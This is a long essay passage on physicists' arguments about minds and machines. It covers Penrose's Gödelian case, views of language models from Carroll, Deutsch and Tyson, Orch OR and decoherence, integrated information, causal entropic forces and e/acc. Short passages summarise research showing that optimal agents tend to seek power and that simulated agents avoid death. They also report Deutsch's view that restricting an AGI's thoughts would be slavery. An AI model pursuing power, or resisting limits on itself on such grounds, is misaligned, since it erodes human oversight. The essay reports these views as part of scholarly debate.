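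Stern himself doesn't find the proof convincing. KF proves "λ or not λ", but it also proves that this sentence is not true. So by its own standard KF proves things that are not true, whereas the debate about minds and machines assumes that a good proof establishes a truth. The contradiction in Stern's proof arises because the supposition requires every theorem of ordinary logic to be true, which KF rules out. Stern calls this a "pathological feature" of such theories and says an argument that depends on it has no intuitive support.

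The conclusion is also strange because KF proves that the mind is not a machine but can't prove that this statement is true. Stern explains that under the rules Maudlin proposed for using the theory, people may assert and believe that the mind is not a machine, but they may not believe that this statement is *true*.

The proof also does little to help Penrose because of how it works. The only fact it uses about F is that F proves "λ or not λ". The later steps show that this sentence can't be absolutely provable, whether or not the mind is a machine. The idealised mind therefore differs from the machine in being unable to prove something that the machine proves, which is the opposite of what Penrose needed.

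### The logicians' verdict

Logicians have not accepted the second argument. Bringsjord (2000), in *A Refutation of Penrose's Godelian Case Against Artificial Intelligence*, found many technical faults in the version in *Shadows of the Mind* and judged that, at best, it committed one of three standard fallacies, such as assuming what it set out to prove. Penrose still defended it in a 2006 lecture for Gödel's centenary and in a version published in 2011.

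None of this proves mechanism, and Feferman rejected both mechanism and Penrose's argument. Koellner doubts that the question is well posed, because it depends on such an extreme idealisation of the mind. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, he compared joining the debate to entering Kafka's castle, where one accepts an implausible scenario and "from there everything proceeds rationally".

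The work did clarify truth and absolute provability. Logicians now know that several principles that seem obvious separately are inconsistent together, so anyone who wants to use them against mechanism must first say how to restrict them. Stern suggested that opponents of mechanism look for an argument that does not rely on Gödel's theorems.

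## Physicists who called language models mere imitation

Penrose's argument was about computers in general, including ones nobody had built. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, interviewers could ask physicists about a particular machine, and several replied that it only imitated thought. They gave four reasons: language models recombine text that people wrote, they have no model of the world, they can't create new explanations, and they aren't conscious. The first two are mostly claims about how the machines work, which experiments can test. The third is partly about what counts as creative, and the fourth is mostly about what "intelligence" means.

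### What the speakers had tried

Sabine Hossenfelder, a theoretical physicist with a popular YouTube channel, made a video about chatbots in March 2023. A user of OpenAI's forum copied the video's description and repeated one of her tests (AlexDeM, 2023, *Sabine Hossenfelder*). In a podcast that November, Sean Carroll, a physicist and philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, described more tests than anyone else (Carroll, 2023, *AI Thinks Different*). David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who pioneered quantum computing, was using ChatGPT many times a day when he spoke to the investor Naval around the end of 2023 (*The Deutsch Files I*).

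In *Sam Altman shows me GPT-5 and what's next*, Abram reminded Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4, the leading model of that year, had outscored 90% of people on three American admissions exams, the SAT, LSAT and GRE. Altman replied that a system could do all that and still lack much of what people are good at.

| Date | Speaker | Known tests | Models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
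| March 2023 | Hossenfelder | Asked ChatGPT which of two cities is further north | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 came out three days later |
| August 2023 | Kaku | None known | GPT-4 |
| November 2023 | Carroll | Puzzles for ChatGPT and GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| About the end of 2023 | Deutsch | Daily use, including requests for pictures | GPT-4 with an image generator |
| 2025 | Penrose | None known on a modern chatbot | "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering |
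| March 2026 | Tyson | None known | Agents that can write software and assist with research |

Penrose told Fink (2020), in *Roger Penrose's singular mind*, that he had twice taken part in Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. He once typed that he believed they had met before, and the computer's response was a "complete blank". That was reasonable evidence about the older programs he had tried, but it is little evidence about ChatGPT, which came out two years after the interview.

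### Recombined text

Kaku made this claim most literally when he said that chatbots "simply rearrange whatever is on the internet already" (NextShark, *Theoretical physicist Michio Kaku*). He was comparing them with quantum computing, and according to Fortune (2023), he thought the excitement about chatbots could overshadow a coming breakthrough in that field.

Carroll found an example that counts against Kaku's comparison of chatbots to tape recorders. He asked GPT to plan a university course on philosophical naturalism, and its first suggested reading was an overview by the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in the *Oxford Companion to Naturalism*. Neither the overview nor the book exists, and a tape recorder can't play back something that nobody recorded. The example does support Kaku's complaint that chatbots can't tell true from false. Kaku could reply that the model was recombining single words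 rather than longer snippets from the web, but people also recombine words when they write a sentence.

The linguist Emily Bender, who helped to popularise the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, makes a better version of the imitation argument. In a debate covered by the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, she argued that people understand language with the help of context and cues from the speaker, while a model learns only from the form of the words. In her view, a chatbot's answers make sense because the reader gives them meaning. Her argument allows for models producing sentences that nobody has written before, but it is harder to test, because if understanding requires contact with something beyond text, no written answer could prove that a model has it. Newer models also interpret images, which weakens the premise that they learn only from words.

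In March 2026, Tyson asked a panellist whether a language model was "a statistical grabbing of words" that other people had used online, and she said that was absolutely correct. He had sounded more impressed in 2023, when he said computers "have mastered language and culture" (Fox News, *Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson warns AI could be 'nail in the coffin'*).

### A model of the world

Carroll considered this the most important objection. He used "a model of the world" to mean something inside the program that corresponds to facts about reality, such as that space has three dimensions. Developers train a language model to continue text plausibly, not to represent anything, so he thought it would be "remarkable" if it had ended up with such a model anyway. He accepted that this could happen if modelling the world was the best way to produce plausible sentences. But fluent answers couldn't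 show that it had happened, because training rewards fluency. He therefore looked for questions that nobody was likely to have written about.

He asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself if he picked up a cast-iron skillet with his bare hands, having used it the day before in a 500-degree oven. ChatGPT warned him of severe burns, although the pan had had a day to cool. He also asked GPT-4 who would usually win at chess if opposite edges of the board were joined. The kings start at opposite ends of the same column, so on this board they are neighbours, and White can capture the black king on the first move. GPT-4 wrote at length about altered strategies and concluded that White might keep some advantage.

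A third example is less convincing. Carroll asked GPT-4 whether the product of two integers is more likely to be prime as the numbers grow, and the answer was that a prime is very unlikely and becomes less likely. He thought this was wrong because the product of two integers greater than 1 is never prime, but he admitted that his question didn't exclude 1. The chance of a prime product is 8% for two whole numbers picked at random from 1 to 10, and 0.5% for two picked from 1 to 100, so GPT-4's first answer was defensible. The real mistake came later, in the claim that two integers greater than 1 "almost always" have a composite product.

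The chess answer is good evidence that GPT-4 hadn't worked out what the board looked like. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because a system might have a usable model of kitchens but not of unusual chessboards, or might have a model and fail to use it. Carroll said that none of his examples was definitive.

Hossenfelder had reached a different conclusion eight months earlier, using a weaker model. She wrote that she used to think such systems were "actually pretty dumb", but now believed that "they do understand some of what they do, if not very much". She had noticed their mistakes too. When AlexDeM repeated her test, ChatGPT gave the correct latitudes of London and Toronto, said that Toronto was further north, and then contradicted itself several times when questioned. Carroll would probably have taken this as a sign that ChatGPT had no model of the globe. But if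 understanding comes in degrees, as Hossenfelder thought, a chatbot can make this mistake and still understand something.

### Carroll's change of mind

In *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins*, Carroll (2026) said in August that the evidence had "shifted my credences", or degrees of belief, "in important ways". AI company leaders had not persuaded him, as he thought they were experts in computing but not in how minds work. His guest, Chandra Sripada, is a professor of philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan who also knows language models well.

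Sripada's evidence came from effects that psychologists had documented in people long before chatbots existed. Readers stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell" because they take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell". People who hear a list of words remember the first and last ones best. People also find a green L among red Ls at once, but need longer if there are also green Ts, because then neither colour nor shape alone identifies it. According to Sripada, language models show the first two effects, and models that can process images show the third.

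Copying habits from human writing doesn't easily explain the match, because ordinary writing contains little about which words people forget from a list. Sripada also cited Anthropic research that looked inside a model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The model had chosen "rabbit" as the final word before it wrote the words leading up to it, so producing one word at a time doesn't prevent it from planning ahead.

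He also explained the mistake that had impressed Carroll most, the failure to count the Rs in "strawberry". Models receive text in chunks called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words and seldom single letters. The mistake is therefore better evidence of how a model receives text than of how it reasons.

Carroll is now persuaded that language models have rediscovered some human ways of thinking. He added that this doesn't make them conscious or morally responsible, and that he would change his mind again if the evidence changed. In 2023 he had said that people may hold opinions outside their field if they hold them loosely. This is close to Ballantyne's advice, and Carroll seems to have followed it.

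### New explanations

Deutsch told Naval that ChatGPT "never was intelligent" and that it doesn't understand what people write to it or its own replies. One of his examples was a picture he had requested of Socrates with the young Plato and other friends. He asked for a taller Plato and mentioned that Plato was a wrestler. The next version showed Plato bare-chested, and Deutsch couldn't get him clothed with several more prompts. Deutsch said that even the worst human artist would understand such an instruction.

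Deutsch's deeper objection concerns creativity, which he regards as guessing at an explanation, finding out where it fails and using the failure to make a better guess. The words "natural" and "selection" existed before Darwin, but Darwin gave them a new meaning that solved a very old problem. *On the Origin of Species* is somewhere among all possible books of its length, but nobody could have found it by searching through them. This is a good argument against blind search, but it is less effective against language models, which don't search blindly. Deutsch himself guessed that ChatGPT could continue Darwin's first sentence with a page of good English that added nothing to it.

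Deutsch also argued that nobody can define creativity, because a definition would confine it to a formal system. For example, he said a system limited to the axioms of arithmetic could never produce Gödel's theorem. But Peano arithmetic can prove that theorem about itself, though it can't prove its own Gödel sentence.

But he did tell Naval what would change his mind: "So, if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong." He added that he didn't expect them to prove it "or anything like it". Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude's help in November 2026. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) puts the proof at about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified it. Aaronson (2026) meant the title of *The stochastic parrots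 have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as a joke about the old insult, but some readers scolded him for insulting the machines.

Whether this meets Deutsch's condition depends on who "they" are. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stressed that Alpöge guided the work for months and argued that current AI could not have done it alone. Deutsch could therefore reply that a mathematician proved the hypothesis with an excellent tool, which would be fair if Alpöge supplied the decisive ideas, but not if Claude did. Deutsch does not appear to have commented.

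By then he had agreed to a stricter test. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates his meeting with Altman to 24 September 2025. Altman asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing if the model could also explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". The Riemann proof wouldn't pass this test if, as seems likely, Alpöge chose the problem. But choosing a problem and solving it are different abilities, and in the earlier interview Deutsch had asked only for a proof.

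De Toffoli and Duede give a philosophical reply in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and they deny that the AI proofs qualify. On that definition, a correct result that nobody understands is not a proof, however well a computer has checked it. The dispute is then about the purpose of mathematics, and a better model could settle it only by writing proofs that people can follow.

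### Consciousness

Penrose prefers the name "artificial cleverness" because he reserves the word "intelligence" for conscious beings. This choice of words doesn't imply that an unconscious machine would fail any exam.

In an interview quoted in Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"*, he said that AI devices will not be conscious "unless they bring new ideas". This condition is surprising because he believes that no computation can produce consciousness, yet it suggests that new ideas from a computer would count as evidence against him. He may have meant only that he is sure computers won't have any.

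Carroll, Deutsch and Penrose all denied that the chatbots they were discussing could think as people do, but Carroll and Deutsch reject Penrose's general thesis. Penrose thinks a better program of the same general kind would make no difference. Carroll sees nothing in human consciousness or reasoning that a computer couldn't in principle duplicate. In 2023 he said that language models lack feelings because their history differs from that of animals. Evolution shaped animals to keep their bodies in balance, so they get hungry or cold and act on it, but nobody had tried very hard to build this into a chatbot. Deutsch thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can think as people do, is inevitable, but he regards current AI as its opposite, according to Siskin's notes on one of his talks, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*.

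CBS News' *Neil deGrasse Tyson on what AI lacks* quotes Tyson as saying that chatbot replies have "no soul". He was probably complaining about the prose rather than making the same objection, because he immediately added that the replies have no personality.

### Useful, dangerous or both

These physicists all thought a machine could be useful without thinking. Kaku expected chatbots to raise productivity. Deutsch called ChatGPT "incredibly useful" and admitted that he had expected to wait decades for one so good. Carroll took an idea for his course from the syllabus that listed a nonexistent book. He expected AI to matter at least as much as smartphones and perhaps as much as electricity.

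They disagreed more about danger. Carroll said in 2023 that he wasn't very worried about existential risks. In 2020, Penrose was mainly concerned that people would believe machines understand things when they don't. Deutsch believes people could in principle match any superintelligence, and worries instead about how people would treat an AGI. He considers AGIs to be people, so he thinks restricting their thoughts would be slavery.

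Among these physicists, only Tyson changed his position on danger. In 2023 he said that one could "futilely try to ban the progress of AI" or develop tools to tame it, and in a keynote described in InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* he dismissed the idea of AI overlords. In March 2026 he partly reversed his position by calling for a treaty against superintelligence, but not against other AI. He described language models as a statistical grabbing of words that same evening, so he evidently didn't think that description made the technology safe.

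## Theories of intelligence and consciousness drawn from physics

If Penrose is right that computation can't produce consciousness, the brain must contain some process that no computer can simulate. In the 1990s he and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, proposed one. Tegmark later suggested that consciousness is a state of matter. Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer derived intelligent-looking behaviour from a formula about entropy, and Guillaume Verdon argued from thermodynamics that people should build AI faster. All four theories start from respectable physics, but the steps from that physics to conclusions about minds or policy are much less secure.

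### Penrose and Hameroff's quantum theory

In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. Nobody sees a table in two places, and physicists disagree about why. Penrose thinks the reason is gravity. Mass curves space and time, so an object in two places would curve them in two different ways. He argues that this combination is unstable and soon collapses into one of the two states, even if nobody observes it.

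Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, give the formula for the collapse time, which the physicist Lajos Diósi reached independently:

τ = ħ / E, where E = (G/2) ∬ δρ(**r**) δρ(**r′**) / |**r** − **r′**| d³r d³r′

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, G is the gravitational constant, and δρ is the difference in density at each point between the two alternatives. E is the gravitational self-energy of that difference. E grows with the mass that is in two places, so a heavy object collapses sooner than a light one.

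Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that are about 24 nanometres wide and help cells keep their shape. According to the theory, called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulins enter a joint superposition of two shapes, and a moment of conscious experience occurs when it collapses. Penrose supposes that the outcome is neither random nor computable, which would let people see mathematical truths that machines can't reach. But the formula gives only the time of the collapse, so the non-computability of the outcome is a separate assumption.

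*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reviews the values Penrose and Hameroff have used for τ. In the 1990s, they set it at 25 milliseconds to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. This requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, the number in a few thousand neurons. In 2014 they began to use times as short as 10⁻⁷ seconds, which would require about 10¹⁵ tubulins. A superposition is easier to preserve for such a short time, but thoughts take hundreds of milliseconds. They therefore proposed that microtubule vibrations with slightly different frequencies interfere to produce slower rhythms, much as two mistuned strings produce a slow beat.

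For a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, the energy E is about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, roughly a trillionth of the thermal energy of a single molecule at body temperature. The superposition would have to survive despite the heat around it.

### The decoherence dispute

Decoherence is the rapid loss of quantum superposition when a system interacts with its surroundings. Suppose a grain of dust in water is in two places at once. The first water molecule to bounce off it carries away information about the grain's position, and for practical purposes this destroys the superposition.

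Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (published in *Physical Review E* in 2000), calculated how quickly decoherence would destroy a quantum superposition in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have about a million ions on both sides of a membrane about 10 nanometres thick at once. Collisions with other ions or water molecules would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

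For microtubules, he considered an electrical kink, a disturbance that travels along the tube, in two places at once. A nearby ion feels a slightly different force depending on where the kink is, and so acquires information about it. Tegmark estimated the decoherence time as

τ ≈ D² √(mkT) / (N g q²),

where D is the microtubule's diameter, m the ion's mass, kT the thermal energy, N the number of elementary charges in the kink (about a thousand), q the elementary charge and g the constant in Coulomb's law of electrical force. The result was about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thoughts take at least a hundredth of a second, so he concluded that the brain is a classical system "by a margin exceeding ten orders of magnitude", and that there was nothing fundamentally wrong with simulating it as an ordinary neural network. He added that a well-protected quantum process elsewhere in the brain wouldn't help, because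 it would decohere as soon as it communicated with the neurons.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002), replied that Tegmark had tested the wrong theory. They agreed with him about neurons, but said that Orch OR relies on tubulins in a superposition of two shapes, not on neurons in superposition or kinks. The atomic nuclei in the two shapes are separated by about the width of a nucleus, some seven orders of magnitude less than the 24 nanometres Tegmark assumed. A smaller separation leaves less trace in the surroundings, so the superposition lasts longer. They also replaced the kink's charge with tubulin's weaker electrical influence, and allowed for the way water reduces electrical forces. With these changes, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. If a gel of the protein actin shielded bundles of microtubules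 and then liquefied to let them communicate, they estimated 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, which would be long enough for the original theory.

The complaint about the wrong theory is fair. Their other main objection, about temperature, is weaker. Tegmark's formula gives longer decoherence times at higher temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters find. This odd result comes from a deliberately generous assumption, that the ion has the smallest spread in position quantum mechanics allows. A real ion in warm water has a larger spread, which would destroy the superposition sooner.

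The reply also has a gap, because its figure of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds uses the electrical properties of one tubulin, while the theory needs at least 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in the same superposition. In Tegmark's formula, the decoherence time shrinks in proportion to the number of charges. If it also shrinks in proportion to the number of tubulins, each exposed to its own surroundings, the figure for the whole group would be below 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. The theory would then depend on the shielding, which was a hypothesis.

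A later recalculation, *Quantum Models of Mind*, got two further answers:

| Estimate by | What is in superposition | Decoherence time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron, firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tegmark | An electrical kink in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin in two shapes | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin in two shapes, shielded by gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
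| *Quantum Models of Mind* | A microtubule state disturbed by ions | 10⁻⁹ |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | A microtubule state disturbed by electric dipoles | 10⁻¹⁶ |

*The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) attributes such disagreements to the method, which takes in contested assumptions about molecules and "returns whatever they imply". Most physicists who have looked at the question have sided with Tegmark, as *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) did. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) qualifies his result, which assumed that the surroundings have no memory of past interactions. It finds that this assumption is accurate for neurons, but that if the surroundings of a microtubule have a much longer memory, his figure is no longer an upper limit. Longer-lived quantum effects would then be possible there,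 but the paper gives no evidence that they exist.

### Hawking's objection

Before Tegmark did the calculation, Hawking had already expected decoherence to defeat the theory. He criticised it in "The Objections of an Unashamed Reductionist", his chapter in *The Large, the Small and the Human Mind* (1997), a book of Penrose's lectures with replies. He suspected Penrose of connecting consciousness with quantum gravity merely because both are mysterious. He also thought that, even if gravity did cause collapse, the effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary decoherence.

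Hawking was uneasy about physicists discussing consciousness, because nobody can measure it from outside. He said that if a little green man turned up on the doorstep, people couldn't tell whether the visitor was conscious or a robot. He preferred to talk about intelligence, which can be tested. His later warnings about AI also concern intelligence and don't depend on whether machines have experiences.

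The remark about two mysteries is a little unfair. Penrose reasoned that the known laws of physics are computable, so a non-computable process must lie where those laws are incomplete, and wave-function collapse is an obvious gap. But this is a reason to look for new physics in the brain only if Gödel's theorem shows that human thought isn't computation, and logicians have not accepted Penrose's arguments that it does.

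### Experiments up to 2026

The best-known test took place under a mountain at Gran Sasso in Italy. In Diósi's version of the theory, collapse comes from random noise that also jostles charged particles, which makes them emit radiation. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector (*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, 2021). In about 62 days they recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, where known sources should have produced 506. The simplest version of the theory, which has no adjustable parameters, would have added more than 100,000 events.

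That version is therefore wrong, and a much larger detector, XENONnT, has since made the limit about eight times stricter. But Curceanu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original experiment, stress that the experiment did not test Penrose's formula for the collapse time. Penrose has never specified how the collapse unfolds, so his proposal doesn't predict any radiation. It survived because it was less specific than Diósi's, so the result gives it little support. A direct test would put a small mirror into a superposition and measure how long the superposition lasted, but nobody can yet isolate a mirror well enough.

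Biologists have studied microtubules themselves. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, Aarat Kalra and colleagues found that energy from absorbed light spreads about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres, respectively. Another group found signs of superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together and more strongly than they would separately.

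These results suggest that quantum effects can occur in microtubules at room temperature, which many critics had doubted, but they fall far short of what Orch OR needs. The 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin unit, and the theory requires coherence across thousands of neurons or more. Light excites electrons, whereas Penrose's collapse depends on displaced mass. In simulations reported in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026), realistic disorder broke up long-range coherence into small patches. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a 2026 review, finds no empirical support for long-lived coherence in microtubules at body temperature.

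Anaesthesia offers a more direct test of whether microtubules matter to consciousness. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and timed how long they took to pass out under isoflurane. With the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, and seven of the eight showed a delay. However, all the sessions with the drug came after those without it, so the rats may have become used to isoflurane. The researchers calculated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But four rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer in later sessions than in early ones, although over a longer period. Ma and Wang report that a study in mice broadly replicated the drug's effect, so it may well be real.

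Even then, it would be evidence about microtubules, not quantum mechanics. Neurons use microtubules as tracks to transport materials, and a drug that alters the tracks might affect anaesthesia without any quantum effect. Wiest (2025), whose laboratory ran the rat experiment, replies in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* that isoflurane does weaken signals between neurons, but apparently not through microtubules. Wiest also argues that Tegmark's calculation assumed thermal equilibrium, which living things reach only when they die. A laser shows that a steady supply of energy can maintain coherence at room temperature. That is a good reply to the claim that coherence is impossible in a warm brain, but researchers still have to find it there. Echternach (2026), an independent researcher sympathetic to the idea of quantum effects in microtubules, calls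 in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* for direct measurements of how long coherence lasts in them and accepts that any link to consciousness is unproven.

### Consciousness as a state of matter

In *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014), Tegmark suggested that conscious matter, which he called "perceptronium", is ordinary matter in a special arrangement. He compared it to ice, water and steam, which consist of the same molecules and differ only in how the molecules are arranged and move. His theory doesn't require a quantum computer in the brain, and it extends substrate independence from intelligence to experience.

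The arrangement would have to store and process a lot of information, be fairly independent of its surroundings, and be integrated, which means that it doesn't fall apart into separate systems. Tegmark took the idea of integration from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Tononi's integrated information theory, first published in 2004, holds that a system is conscious to the degree that the whole contains information beyond what its parts contain separately. Tononi calls this quantity Φ (phi) and has revised its definition several times. Tegmark used a simpler one that also works for quantum systems. It starts from mutual information, which he had used in the decoherence paper too:

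I = S₁ + S₂ − S

S₁ and S₂ are the entropies of two parts of a system, and S is the entropy of the whole. Entropy here is the number of bits needed to specify a state. Two ordinary coins have one bit each and two bits together, so I is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If someone glues the coins so that they always land the same way up, the pair has only one bit, and I is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Φ is the smallest value of I among all the ways of dividing the system into two parts. A gas has a Φ near zero because its molecules are nearly independent.

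Tegmark then found that this measure, Φ, gives implausibly low values. He applied it to John Hopfield's model of memory, a network that settles into one of a limited number of stored patterns. A network with as many neurons as a human brain, about 10¹¹, can store roughly that many patterns at best. Picking out one of them takes only about 37 bits, far less information than a glance at a crowded room seems to contain. The problem was worse for quantum systems, where Φ never exceeded about a quarter of a bit, regardless of the system's size.

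He had trouble with independence as well. When he divided a quantum system into parts that were as independent as possible, nothing in the parts ever changed, so they couldn't think. He described these results as paradoxes and concluded that the theory needed further principles. He also didn't explain why integrated information should feel like anything. Chalmers calls this the hard problem of consciousness, and a better formula for Φ wouldn't solve it.

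Few researchers have tried to develop Tegmark's version, and most of the argument has been about Tononi's. In 2014 Aaronson showed that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Aaronson considered this a refutation, but a supporter can answer that intuitions about grids aren't evidence. In 2025 *Nature* published a large collaboration's test of Tononi's theory and a rival theory, which supporters of both had agreed on in advance. Tononi's theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. The experimenters didn't find this sustained synchronisation, though some of the theory's other predictions did better.

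### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, and Freer, a mathematician, proposed in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013) that intelligent behaviour comes from keeping as many futures open as possible. They did not try to explain consciousness.

They adapted an idea from ordinary physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its molecules have many more ways to be tangled than straight, so random motion tends to tangle them. Physicists call this an entropic force and write it as temperature times the rate at which entropy increases with position. Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the formula but changed what it counts:

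F = T ∇S

S is now the entropy of all the paths the system could follow over a fixed period τ, starting from its present state. If all N paths are equally likely, S is proportional to the logarithm of N. ∇S points in the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. F therefore pushes the system towards states from which it could follow more paths.

In their best-known simulation, a pole hangs from a cart that can roll left and right. Nobody tells the program to balance the pole. At each moment it does the following:

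1. It takes the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, and simulates many random futures of length τ.
2. It estimates from them how S would change if the cart were further to the left or right.
3. It pushes the cart in the direction that increases S.

The cart swings the pole upright and keeps it there because an upright pole has more possible futures. A uniform pole one metre long with a mass of 100 grams has about one joule more energy upright than hanging down. From the upright position, a slight nudge lets it fall either way and reach almost any angle and speed, while a hanging pole can do little but sway until something supplies that joule. This works only if the time horizon τ is long enough to include those futures. Over a hundredth of a second, the pole would hardly move from either position, so raising it would add few possible futures.

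In other simulations, a disk used a smaller disk as a tool to get at a third one, and two disks cooperated to pull an object within reach. Wissner-Gross presented the formula in a 2013 TED talk as an equation for intelligence.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *The New Yorker* that May. They pointed out that apes given a choice between grapes and cucumbers grab the grapes, and don't wait forever to keep both options open. People deliberately give up options when they marry, and this doesn't make them unintelligent. Marcus and Davis thought the paper offered at most some mathematical tools that worked on toy problems.

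The examples are effective against the claim that intelligence is nothing more than keeping options open. That claim could explain why an ape eats, since eating lets it live longer and have more options later, but not why it prefers grapes. The physics is also less natural than the formula makes it look. A rubber band's pull depends only on its present state, whereas the causal entropic force depends on simulated futures, so something has to know the laws of motion and do the simulating. In another of the paper's examples, a particle under this force moves to the middle of its box and stays near it, which a real gas molecule doesn't do. The formula describes a planning method, and the simulation of the future supplies much of the intelligence.

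The idea has lasted as a planning method, although it wasn't entirely new. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had proposed "empowerment", which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. In 2024, Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues published a related principle in *Nature Communications*, in which simulated agents try to vary their future actions and states as widely as possible. Their agents avoided death without being told to, because a dead agent has no options, and their cart and pole kept moving through many positions instead of just balancing.

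*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, treats keeping options open as a way to reach goals, not as the goal itself. For example, one door might lead to a single outcome and another to a hall with three more to choose from. If an agent is equally likely to prefer any of the four outcomes, the hall has a three in four chance of being its best choice. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result for many simple environments. Their argument resembles Omohundro's point about survival and resources, and neither requires a new force of nature.

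### The thermodynamic case for accelerating AI

Verdon worked on quantum computing at X, Alphabet's research laboratory, and later founded Extropic, a company that designs chips that compute with thermal noise. He also wrote on Twitter as "Based Beff Jezos" and helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for faster technological progress that opposes most attempts to slow AI. *Forbes* revealed his identity in December 2023. By then e/acc had admirers among technology investors, including Marc Andreessen, who had named the account one of the patron saints of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

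A 2022 post on the movement's principles, published under the pseudonym, bases its case on physics. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and dissipate more energy.
2. Life does this well, and intelligent civilisations do it better.
3. The universe therefore favours larger and more intelligent civilisations.
4. People should go along with this "will of the universe" and build AI as fast as they can.

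The first step borrows from Jeremy England, a physicist who was then at MIT. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), England derived a minimum for the entropy that anything must produce when it copies itself:

ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here g is the rate at which something copies itself, δ is the rate at which the copies spontaneously fall apart into their ingredients, and ΔS is in units of Boltzmann's constant. If something copies itself once an hour and would fall apart once in a thousand hours, it must produce at least ln(1,000), or about 6.9, units of entropy per copy. In later work on what he called dissipative adaptation, England argued that matter driven by an external energy source may be more likely to end up in shapes that absorbed and dissipated a lot of energy while they formed.

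Neither result fully supports the first step. The inequality sets a minimum for how much a replicator must dissipate, but it doesn't imply that replicators try to dissipate as much as possible. Dissipative adaptation comes closer, but it is a tendency under particular conditions, and it is still uncertain how much of biology it explains. It also doesn't cover intelligence. The second step is doubtful too, because the Sun has no intelligence but radiates about 20 trillion times as much power as all of humanity uses.

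Even if physics does favour intelligent civilisations that use more and more energy, it doesn't follow that people should want them. Physics also favours the decay of bodies and the spread of fires, and nobody concludes that doctors and firefighters are doing wrong. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that facts about what *is* the case don't imply what people *ought* to do without a further premise about what is good. Verdon's argument needs a premise such as "more dissipation is better", which few people would accept once they saw it implied that forest fires are good. The post avoids this premise by referring to turning free energy into "utility", but that word already contains the value judgement that the physics was supposed to provide. The argument also gives little reason to campaign for the outcome. Campaigning is pointless if the outcome is inevitable, and if people can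 prevent it, they have to decide on other grounds whether they should.

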